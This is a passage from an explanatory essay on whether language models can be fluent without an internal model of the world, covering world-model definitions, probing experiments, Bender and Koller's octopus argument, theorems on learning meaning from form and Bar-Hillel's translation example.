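# Can Language Competence Exist Without a Model of the World?

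## What language competence and a world model are

A language model is a neural network that learns to write by predicting text. In training, the network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Repeating this over a vast amount of text from the web produces a system that can write essays and hold a conversation. It writes by making the same kind of prediction, picking a token, adding it to the text, and repeating. Developers usually train the network further afterwards, for example on human ratings of its answers.

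Nothing in that procedure refers to the world. People wrote the training text about kitchens, wars and football results, but a network trained on text alone receives only the text. Specialists disagree about whether such a system can be fluent in a language without also representing the things the language is about. According to Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, researchers in language processing split almost evenly in a 2022 survey on whether a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

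The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them using the surrounding tokens. It computes the probabilities for the next token from the last list in the last layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Because they change with every text, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends, any representation of what a particular text describes has to be in the activations.

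### Getting language right and using it

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two skills that the word "fluent" covers. One is formal competence, the ability to use correct grammar and word forms and to know which words fit where in a sentence. Someone with this skill writes "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep", because the verb agrees with "dogs" even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to it. Formal competence also includes knowing unusual cases, such as that "a days" is ungrammatical but "a beautiful five days in New York" is acceptable.

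Functional competence is using language in the world. Mahowald and colleagues include four abilities in it: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a text unfolds, and understanding other people. One of their examples is "You're 15, you can't go to a bar." The sentence would be just as grammatical with 50 in place of 15, but seeing why only the original makes sense requires knowing about drinking ages and making a small inference.

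An old failure shows language competence without an accurate world model. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) recalls a test passage in which Janet and Penny shop for a present for Jack. Janet proposes a top, Penny objects that he already has one, and the model must continue from "He will". In 2020, the language model GPT-3 continued that he will get a top, and then had Janet announce that she would get Jack a top. The grammar is fine, and Janet is the right person to speak next, but the continuation doesn't account for Penny's objection. Newer models handle this passage, though similar lapses were still easy to find when Andreas spoke in 2024.

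The answer therefore depends partly on what "fluent" means. If it means only formal competence, fluency without much knowledge of the world seems easy to imagine. If it means producing many pages of coherent text, it already requires keeping track of who has what, and a critic can fairly say that this definition partly answers the question. We can test either kind of competence by looking at what a system writes, but saying that the system has a world model is a claim about its internal workings.

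### From Craik to robotics companies

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, which lets it try out alternatives before acting. Five years later the psychologist Edward Tolman reported that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents this finding alongside Craik's proposal. AI researchers took up the idea early. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it from SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop, to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who by the late 1980s had given up on internal models and held that "the world is its own best model".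 Deep learning revived the idea because networks could build their own approximations of an environment, which programmers had previously written by hand.

The term is now used too broadly to be useful. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a world model is a component that predicts how the environment will change when the program acts. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company on this idea, uses the term in roughly that sense. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes him describing something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". The same article describes start-ups that build "world models" for robots and for video games whose scenery adapts to the player. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs is one of these start-ups, calls the term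 one of the most overloaded in AI. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts the products by their output: renderers produce images, simulators produce a faithful description of a scene's geometry and physics, and planners produce actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition.

The sense that matters for language models is narrower and closer to Craik's. A world model in this sense is a representation that a network forms internally, that no one designed as a component, and that corresponds in some simple way to what the text is about. A network that has only processed text might have one, while a commercial "world model" may well lack one. World Labs notes that a renderer can produce a flawless aerial shot of a city whose buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive through the streets.

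### A definition that experiments can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define this sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their first example is a robot vacuum cleaner.

The world, *W*, is the actual living room. An observation function, α, turns the world into data, *X*, which here is the image from the robot's camera. The network, *f*, turns the data into an output, *Y*, which here is the commands to the motors. If we split the network at a middle layer, its first part, *f₁*, computes activations, *Z*, from the data, and its second part, *f₂*, computes the output from those activations.

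Next, choose a simplified version of the world, *M*. For the robot this is its position on a floor plan. A modelling function φ takes the real room to the floor plan and drops everything else, such as the colour of the curtains. The activations contain the world model *M* if there is a map *g* that recovers the same floor-plan position from them:

*g*(*f₁*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*) for every state *w* of the world.

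The room can therefore be mapped to the floor plan either directly or through the camera and half the network, and both routes must give the same floor plan. Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. If the match is only partial, the world model explains part of the network's behaviour, and heuristics (shortcut rules that work in common cases) may explain the rest.

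Both φ and *g* must be simple. Otherwise one could pick any *g* and call its output the "simplified world", which would make the definition worthless. In practice *g* is usually linear (a weighted sum of activations) or just the activation of a single neuron. The usual standard for φ is that a person can understand and apply it.

The laboratory version of *g* is a probe. Researchers run a trained network on texts about which they know some fact, record the activations, and train a small classifier to predict the fact from them, leaving the network unchanged. They then test the classifier on texts it has not seen. Andreas explains that probes are kept small because a powerful one could infer the situation itself, and its success would then be evidence about the probe and not about the language model. Even a small probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which answer, so researchers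 also train probes on control tasks, which attach random labels to words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. If a probe does as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence about the concept.

Passing this test is still too easy, and Li and colleagues add qualifiers to exclude the cheap ways of doing so.

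A world model is *learned* if no equally simple map takes the raw data to *M*. This condition avoids crediting the network with something its input already contained. It matters for text because counts of which words occur near each other already contain some rough geographic information.

It is *emergent* if no simple map takes the output to *M*. Sentiment is not emergent in a network whose task is to report the sentiment of a text, because the task requires the network to represent it. Some other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

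A world model is *causal* if the network's output depends on it. Suppose one group of activations encodes a perfect floor plan, but the rest of the network uses only the other group. A probe would find the floor plan even though it had no effect on the output. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations to encode a different fact, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as the new fact would require. Formally, they pick some aspect *A* of the output and test whether *M* predicts it. If *M* determines the entire output, the model is causally complete. Li and colleagues think a causally complete model is unlikely ever to be found in a system like ChatGPT.

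The causal condition matters most of the three, because the information a probe can read from a network often differs from what the network uses. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the limitations of probing in *Probing Classifiers*, and recent experiments have measured this one. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features used by a probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with those used by the model itself, and found an overlap of about 12%. Disabling the shared features flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random sets. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for the relation between a concept and its parent category. In Qwen3 14B, a linear map often recovered the relation reasonably well, but the directions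 it found had only weak control over the words the model predicted. In two Llama models, reading and control both worked fairly well. The gap therefore varies between models, and researchers have to test for it in each one.

The last qualifier, *local*, loosens the definition by allowing a representation to match the world only in some situations, such as texts from one domain, and to have no explanatory power elsewhere. It guards against concluding that a network models the world because it models beakers of coloured liquid. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

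### The sentiment neuron

Their worked example comes from an older network. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. When they examined its 4,096 units, one of them tracked whether the review was favourable. The definition fits the case like this:

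| Part | Robot vacuum | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| World *W* | The living room | Reviewers, their feelings, the writing of reviews |
| Data *X* | Camera image | Text of the review so far |
| Activations *Z* | Numbers inside the control network | Values of the 4,096 units |
| Output *Y* | Motor commands | Probabilities for the next character |
| Simplified world *M* | Position on a floor plan | The reviewer's sentiment |
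| Map *g* | A simple function of the activations | Reading one unit |
| Aspect of output *A* | The robot's motion | Tone of the generated text, as people judge it |

*g* closely matches the human labels. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that one unit sorted positive from negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

Whether the model counts as learned depends on how much a "simple" map is allowed to do. No single character of a review reveals its sentiment, so if a simple map can read only one coordinate, the network has clearly done some work. But a standard classifier that uses short sequences of words reached 91.87% on the same film reviews, so a somewhat richer map from the text performs nearly as well as the neuron. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing simple maps on different spaces is subtle, as their own favourite example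 shows.

The emergence condition is easier to meet. The network outputs probabilities for the next character, and nobody could tell from those whether the customer liked the hammock.

To test whether the unit had a causal effect, Radford and colleagues fixed it at 1 or −1 and had the network generate text. At 1, the network produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. The unit did control sentiment, but only loosely, since negative samples sometimes contained a cheerful sentence. The control was also incomplete in the technical sense, since sentiment alone does not determine which letter comes next.

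*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) questions the neuron's importance. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the inputs of a sentiment classifier, accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and accuracy on another set of film reviews rose slightly. A hundred randomly chosen neurons usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Sentiment is evidently spread widely through the network. These findings don't refute the causal result, however, because they come from removing the neuron from a classifier's inputs, not from the network while it was generating text.

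Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with reading this neuron as a model of the writer's mind. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of short reviews cut accuracy from about 92% to 52%, close to guessing, for a classifier that used all the units. One added word would not reverse a reviewer's opinion, so the activations seem to follow the tone of the most recent text more than any settled view of the person behind it. Radford and colleagues described the unit as an estimate of *local* sentiment. The model is also local in Li and colleagues' sense, as OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the network struggles more the further a text departs from reviews.

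### States, dynamics and grades of model

The definition covers states, or how things stand at a given moment. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next, and say that testable criteria for dynamics would be a valuable extension. A network could therefore meet every condition above without being able to work out what happens next. Craik, who cared about trying out alternatives, would consider that an incomplete model at best. Van Duijn and colleagues also require more for a world model in what they call the strong sense. It must be coherent, forming one consistent picture instead of many fragments, and must support generalisation to new situations.

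Andreas prefers to treat being a model as a matter of degree, and grades models by the questions people can answer with them. His examples are models of the solar system. A map shows which planet is largest or how much farther from the sun Saturn is than Mercury, but not where anything will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, does show this, because turning the crank moves the planets along their orbits. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because its maker built the actual orbits into the gears. Answering that question requires a simulator, which computes the motions from the forces between the bodies and can start from any arrangement. Each step up lets people answer more questions but takes more work to build and run. Mitchell places the lookup table, a stored list of answers that barely counts as a model, below all of these.

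In 2024, Andreas placed language models somewhere between the map and the orrery when they generate ordinary text, and said they could begin to answer harder questions when they used tools or wrote out intermediate steps. On his scale, asking whether a language model has a world model is not very useful unless we also specify which questions the world model should answer and how much work is left to whatever uses it.

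### Three questions and three positions

The question of whether language competence can exist without a model of the world combines three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether it is logically possible. A big enough lookup table might show that it is, even if nobody could ever build one. The second is whether anyone can build such a system with finite data and a finite network, given that it must handle sentences that were not in its data. The third is whether existing language models are such systems, which researchers study mainly with probes and interventions. People often talk past each other because they answer one question and claim to have answered another, as when they use the lookup table to draw conclusions about what a trained network contains, or take a map found inside one network as proof that every fluent system must have one.

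Three positions dominate the debate:

- Text alone cannot teach meaning: a system trained only on linguistic form, as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020, has no route from the words to the things outside language that they stand for.
- Fluent language needs a world model: text is "a projection of the world", in the words of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and a network that predicts it well enough has to learn something about what cast the projection.
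- Language and world knowledge can come apart: for Mahowald and colleagues, predicting the next word is enough to master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, which in people relies on different machinery.

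## The case that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known argument that text alone cannot teach meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper defines "form" as everything we can observe about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. It defines "meaning" as a relation between forms and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. For example, a listener understands "Open the window!" by working out which window the speaker has in mind and what should happen to it.

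The conventional meaning of an expression, the part that stays constant across contexts, helps the listener, who then has to infer the rest. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person is unlikely to learn from a dictionary that this involves slipping a hand inside the coat. They have to work it out from the situation and a guess about what the photographer wants.

A language model's training text contains expressions but not the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on form alone can't learn meaning, even in principle, however much text it sees. They allow that it can learn a reflection of meaning, such as which words are similar, and that this is useful in applications.

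### The octopus

The main illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen either island. After listening for long enough, it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

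At first A only wants to chat about her day, and the octopus does well. Small talk mostly serves a social purpose, so the octopus's replies only need to be coherent.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B instructions for building one and asks how it goes. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't build one even if it had the materials. But it has noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mangos" and "nails", and that B used to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes that whoever writes English to her means something by it.

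Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't give her any useful advice, which would expose the deception, but in Bender and Koller's account the bear eats A before she notices.

The story makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is about reference. If shown a coconut and a rope, the octopus couldn't tell which was which. The second predicts that the octopus's messages will eventually go wrong. Bender and Koller support this prediction by pointing out that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That follows only if memorising is the sole alternative to understanding, but a learner that finds general rules in the messages doesn't need to memorise every pair.

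### The room, the dictionary and the four-year-old

Bender and Koller build on two older arguments. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room full of rule books. By following the rules, this person answers questions in Chinese so well that people outside think someone in the room understands the language. Searle concluded that nobody and nothing in the room does. Because he assumed perfect answers from the start, no performance could prove him wrong. Bender and Koller make the riskier claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

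The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary finds each unknown word explained in other unknown words. At some point the learner has to connect a symbol to something that isn't a symbol.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who watched German television didn't pick up German, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds in a few sessions with a speaker but not from recordings. Bender and Koller stress joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show what a very different learner could do with most of the text on the internet. The television programmes also had pictures, so the Dutch children lacked interaction rather than something to look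 at.

Yann LeCun now makes a version of this complaint that rests largely on vision. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report on a recent interview, gives his arithmetic. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each is a little under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which makes about 115 terabytes. By LeCun's estimate, a small child has already seen as much data as the largest language models have read. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* adds that a person would need some 400,000 years to read all that text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Quartz reports that his company's website opened with the declaration "Real intelligence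 does not start in language. It starts in the world." In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called for systems that learn from video, audio and scientific data.

LeCun's main worry is whether text contains enough physical know-how, such as what happens when someone pushes a cup off a table. Whether the word "cup" refers to cups is a separate question, and for Bender and Koller the amount of data is irrelevant. The arithmetic is weak evidence even for LeCun's own conclusion, because video is very repetitive and a byte of it may teach much less than a byte of text. Children born blind take in almost none of those 115 terabytes and still grow up fluent and intelligent.

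### Code without a computer

Bender and Koller's second thought experiment uses the programming language Java instead of English. A program's meaning is easier to define than a sentence's, because we can take it to be the function from the program's inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub. The model gets no compiler and no examples of programs being run. They then ask it to run a program and report the output.

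A companion test adds a large collection of photographs to a model's English training text, with nothing to connect the two, then shows the model a photograph and asks how many dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous. The tests are unfair because the training data lack the relation between form and meaning.

Colleagues pointed out a problem with the Java version. Real code contains unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether other code works and often state what the output should be. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use unit tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. This reply seems inadequate, because a network predicting the rest of a line beginning "assert 2 + 2 ==" does better if it predicts 4, whether or not anyone has explained unit tests to it.

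In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could get from assertions in code. An assertion states that two expressions have the same value in a given context. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to be true, so a large body of code carries information about the values of expressions. To find the upper limit, Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value at a given place in any program, and always gets the right answer. The learner must give each expression an internal representation, so that comparing two representations shows whether the expressions are equal in any context in which both can occur.

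This works for some languages, including those in which every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In plain arithmetic, for example, 2+6 equals 8 in any sum. To encode an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one that equals it. It stops at 8 for both 2+6 and 5+3. It uses that string's position in the list as the code, so equal expressions always get the same code. The learner has then recovered which expressions are equal without ever counting anything.

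The method breaks down when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues' example is a small Python function:

`def leq(): return n < M`

Each program has a specific number in place of *n*. *M* is a constant that no program spells out, and it may be infinite. The learner has to find out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. Suppose it asks about programs in which *n* is 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is "the same" each time. *M* could be infinite or it could be 1,001, and these give different results when *n* is 5,000. However many questions get the answer "the same", some value of *M* just above the largest number tried will fit them all. So no learner can handle every language of this kind after finitely many questions. Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version, in which a text mentions an unspecified number and then says that *n* is less than it.

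The proof is sound, but it supports Bender and Koller less than it seems to. It requires the learner to be perfect over an infinite range. If we cap *n*, the learner can find *M* quickly by halving the range with each question, as Merrill and colleagues note. More importantly, somebody who could run all these programs on a real computer, but couldn't look up *M*, would fail in the same way. The learner fails because its evidence is finite, and contact with the world wouldn't change that unless it revealed *M*. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

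### Two cats and what follows from them

Later work led by the same researcher, William Merrill, reached a more optimistic result by giving the learner more information. People usually avoid contradicting themselves or saying what they have already implied. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat" or "I have a cat", but might say "One is orange". The probability that one sentence follows another therefore depends partly on how their meanings are related.

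Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this into a theorem about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. They start with a very simple speaker who picks at random from the sentences that are true. For such a speaker, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*),

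that is, when saying *x* and then *y* is just as probable as saying *x* twice.

Suppose John is equally likely to have one, two or three cats, and a speaker can say only "at least one", "at least two" or "at least three". The speaker picks at random from the sentences that are true, so if John has one cat, the speaker always says "at least one". The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is about 12%, the same as the probability of "at least two" said twice, because "at least one" is true whenever "at least two" is. The probability of "at least one" followed by "at least two" is also about 12%, but the probability of "at least one" said twice is about 45%, because it includes all the cases where John has one cat. Someone who knew only these probabilities, and not what a cat is, could tell that "at least two" entails "at least one" but not the reverse.

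Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove a similar result for a more realistic speaker, who tries to be informative and brief. This kind of speaker is called Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. The equation is longer, because it has to allow for the effort of saying each sentence:

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of the text. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility proof. There, the learner had to manage with a finite number of yes-or-no answers. Here, the theorem starts from an ideal language model that already has the exact probability of every text.

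No real model is ideal. Estimating the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting would take a collection of about 10 billion sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much text. A network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula needs the probability of saying the same thing twice in a row. People rarely do that, so training does little to make the network's estimate accurate.

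Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, nevertheless tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. It worked well above chance, and usually better in models that predicted text better. But on the broad collections of sentences, the direction was the opposite of what the theory predicts. According to the theory, speakers should avoid sentences that follow from what they have just said, but the models gave such sentences higher probabilities than others. Merrill, Wu and colleagues then looked at books, news and reviews, and found that people repeat themselves far more than an ideal Gricean speaker would, for example when they explain something. At least one sentence in a thousand followed from the sentences just before it, compared with about one in a hundred thousand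 under the theory.

The models had clearly learned something about which sentences follow from which. But the researchers needed human labels to tell whether a high or low score meant entailment, so it is less clear that anyone could have extracted this knowledge without help. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so someone could know everything that follows from "there is a coconut on the beach" and still not recognise a coconut.

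### Does the definition settle the matter in advance?

Whether that last failure matters depends on what we take "meaning" to cover. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful words have no obvious referent. Nobody can point to justice, and perpetual motion machines don't exist, but we can reason about both. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to any particular kind of object. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or track them entirely online, and we would still call them stamps as long as people paid for them to get letters delivered.

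Piantadosi and Hill prefer conceptual role theory, which holds that the meaning of "stamp" depends mostly on how it connects to "letter", "payment" and "delivery", and that reference is an optional part of a word's role. A text-trained model can learn many of these connections because people used them when they wrote the text. The octopus would then partly grasp "coconut" without knowing what coconuts look like. People also have partial concepts. They talked sensibly about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O.

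Bender and Koller anticipated the complaint about their definition. They reply that treating meaning as only a relation between words ignores a core function of language, which is to convey intentions to other people. They have a point, and an ordinary speaker would agree that someone who can't tell a coconut from a rope is missing something about what those words mean. The conceptual-role theory also has problems. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of these debates, points out that if every connection contributes to a word's meaning, a change anywhere in the network could change the meaning of every word. It also notes that Ned Block, the philosopher who developed the theory, wanted conceptual roles to link perception to action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

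Even if we accept Bender and Koller's definition, their argument has a gap. The definition implies that the pairs (*e*, *i*) aren't in the training data, but not that no one could work them out from the data. Scientists routinely make inferences of this kind. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could see only lights moving in the sky and had to guess at what was behind them. They arrived at a good theory partly by preferring simple explanations. An octopus could likewise consider every possible theory of life above the water and keep the simplest one that explains the messages. Piantadosi and Hill make a similar point about gravity, which people can infer from measurements of the moon because gravity moves the moon.

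This seems to be the strongest reply to the claim that learning from form is hopeless, although the comparison isn't perfect. An astronomer with a theory of Mars can point at Mars. The octopus might theorize that the islands contain hard, round things that grow on trees and hold liquid, but it would have to express "hard", "round" and "tree" in terms it also learned from the cable.

### Borrowed reference

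Perhaps the octopus doesn't need to point at anything for its words to refer. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants wandering across sand happen to trace the letters. In the other, a student called Luke texts it, having read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though the only thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead.

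Luke has next to no knowledge or experience of Peano, so that can't be what makes the difference. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen attribute it to the word's history. Luke picked the word up from people who picked it up from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Relying on experts works in a similar way. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they point at an elm and call it a beech, they have said something false, because they use "beech" for whatever the experts use it for.

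A language model's training text has the same kind of history. It consists of words that people used to refer to things, so a model that produces "Peano" may inherit the reference. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it does. They say it depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, and that its lack of sensory contact with the world doesn't settle this. Their closing example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most of us would take him to mean it.

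Most of us would also assume that Izzy wants to get out, and the disagreement has since moved to the role of intentions. In Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Millière and Buckner describe several ways of dealing with this requirement. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue the patterns of past usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that people can pass on a reference by mechanically repeating a word. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald at first compare a model to a library, whose books mean something because people wrote them. They then point out a problem with this view, which is that models can apparently invent new names, for instance for the parts of a picture they have just drawn out of typed characters, and no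 author in the training data can have supplied the reference of a new name. They respond by crediting models with beliefs and intentions if that best explains what the models do.

Even if inherited reference works, it doesn't show that a system can *learn* the relation between words and things, which is what Bender and Koller asked about. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves point out that they are asking whether a system's words *have* that relation. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano although Luke knows almost nothing about him, and a model's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts although the model couldn't pick one out. Because words can refer in this way even when their user knows so little, this kind of reference is no evidence of understanding.

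### What happened to the bear

The behavioural prediction is easier to check. Bender and Koller tested it on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by asking the model to continue a story in which a survival expert tells a man with some sticks how to deal with a bear. One reply was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". Bender and Koller thought the model failed because it hadn't learned what the words meant. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten, five and one answer without a number, and they suggested that no pure language model could complete the sum correctly.

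The suggestion about arithmetic was wrong. Guerzhoy points to work from 2023 in which researchers taught addition to small transformers, the same type of network as GPT-2. Arithmetic was a poor example because Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021 that statements of equality are enough in that case, and a text full of correct sums is full of such statements.

The bear example hasn't held up either, since a current chatbot will tell A not to run, to back away slowly and to make herself look big, and will explain how to lash a sharp stone to the longer stick. Millière and Buckner report that leading models converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person. They also reject the idea that these models just look up stored replies, because the models can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that wasn't in their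 training data.

The success of current chatbots doesn't strictly refute Bender and Koller. Their argument covers systems trained only to predict text, and they explicitly exempted systems whose training data go beyond form. Developers also train today's chatbots on images, on human ratings of their answers, and on tasks where a program checks whether the result is right. It is hard to say how much this extra training contributes, but it probably doesn't explain all of the chatbots' success. Millière and Buckner describe the model before any of these later stages as highly capable at continuing text, though bad at following instructions. The comparison with the octopus is also unfair, because the octopus had overheard only two castaways, whereas a system trained on most of the web has processed a great deal of advice about bears.

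The claim about reference never depended on performance, so none of this refutes it, and new benchmark results can't support it either. Even if the octopus had sent A perfect instructions for making a spear, it couldn't have picked the stick out of a pile of objects, and Searle would still have denied that it understood a word.

### A map of islands nobody has seen

A system that lacks reference may still have a model of the world, as the octopus can show. Suppose A and B often discuss their walks. On A's island, the spring is an hour from the beach, the cave is two hours from the spring, and so on. An octopus that is good at statistics might find that the simplest way to predict these messages is to treat each place name as a point and arrange the points so that the distances between them match the walking times, which would give it a map of the island.

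A scientist who knew the island and could examine the octopus's brain might match each point to a real place. If she moved the point for the cave, the octopus might change what it wrote about the time it takes to get there. The map would then satisfy the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues proposed, including the condition that the output depends on the model. Yet the octopus wouldn't recognise a spring if it saw one. If the messages mentioned only walking times, a mirror image of the map would fit them equally well. The scientist supplies the link between the points and the places, which the definition allows. In a probing experiment, the researchers supply this link when they label the training examples for the probe.

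Putnam made the same point about words with his Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen use to show that inferences don't fix reference. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. Before anyone discovers chemistry, people on the two planets write the same things about "water", but they are writing about different liquids. Identical networks trained in the same way on the two planets' texts would have the same activations for every sentence, so nothing inside either network could determine whether its "water" referred to H₂O or XYZ. If they represented anything, both would still represent a liquid that falls as rain and fills the sea.

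The missing link between words and things may also be easy to add once the structure is there. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples of that link to match the rest of their structure to the real world's. The octopus might be able to locate the cave after seeing only the beach and the spring.

Some philosophers would still hesitate to call the octopus's map a representation of the island. On the theories that Millière and Buckner discuss, an internal state represents something only if it has the function of tracking that thing, because otherwise it could not misrepresent it. Training to predict the next word gives internal states the function of helping to predict words, which isn't obviously the function of tracking caves. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière have argued that later training on human preferences can supply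 the right kind of function. This dispute is about what to call the map. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Pavlick argues that to find out whether the map exists, we have to study the model's internal representations, which we can't do with a thought experiment.

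## The case that fluent language needs a model of the world

In the 1950s, researchers hoped that computers would soon translate scientific papers without human help. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that this hope was unrealistic, because good translation needs knowledge that no dictionary or grammar contains.

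His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which Little John finds the toy box he has been looking for. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into almost any other language has to choose between two words. English readers choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

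The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could work out the sense of any word from its neighbours, provided it looked at enough of them. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for people because they add what they know to what they read. He also gave the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", which contain the same words. A method that looks only at which words occur together has to assign "pen" the same sense in both, so it will get one wrong.

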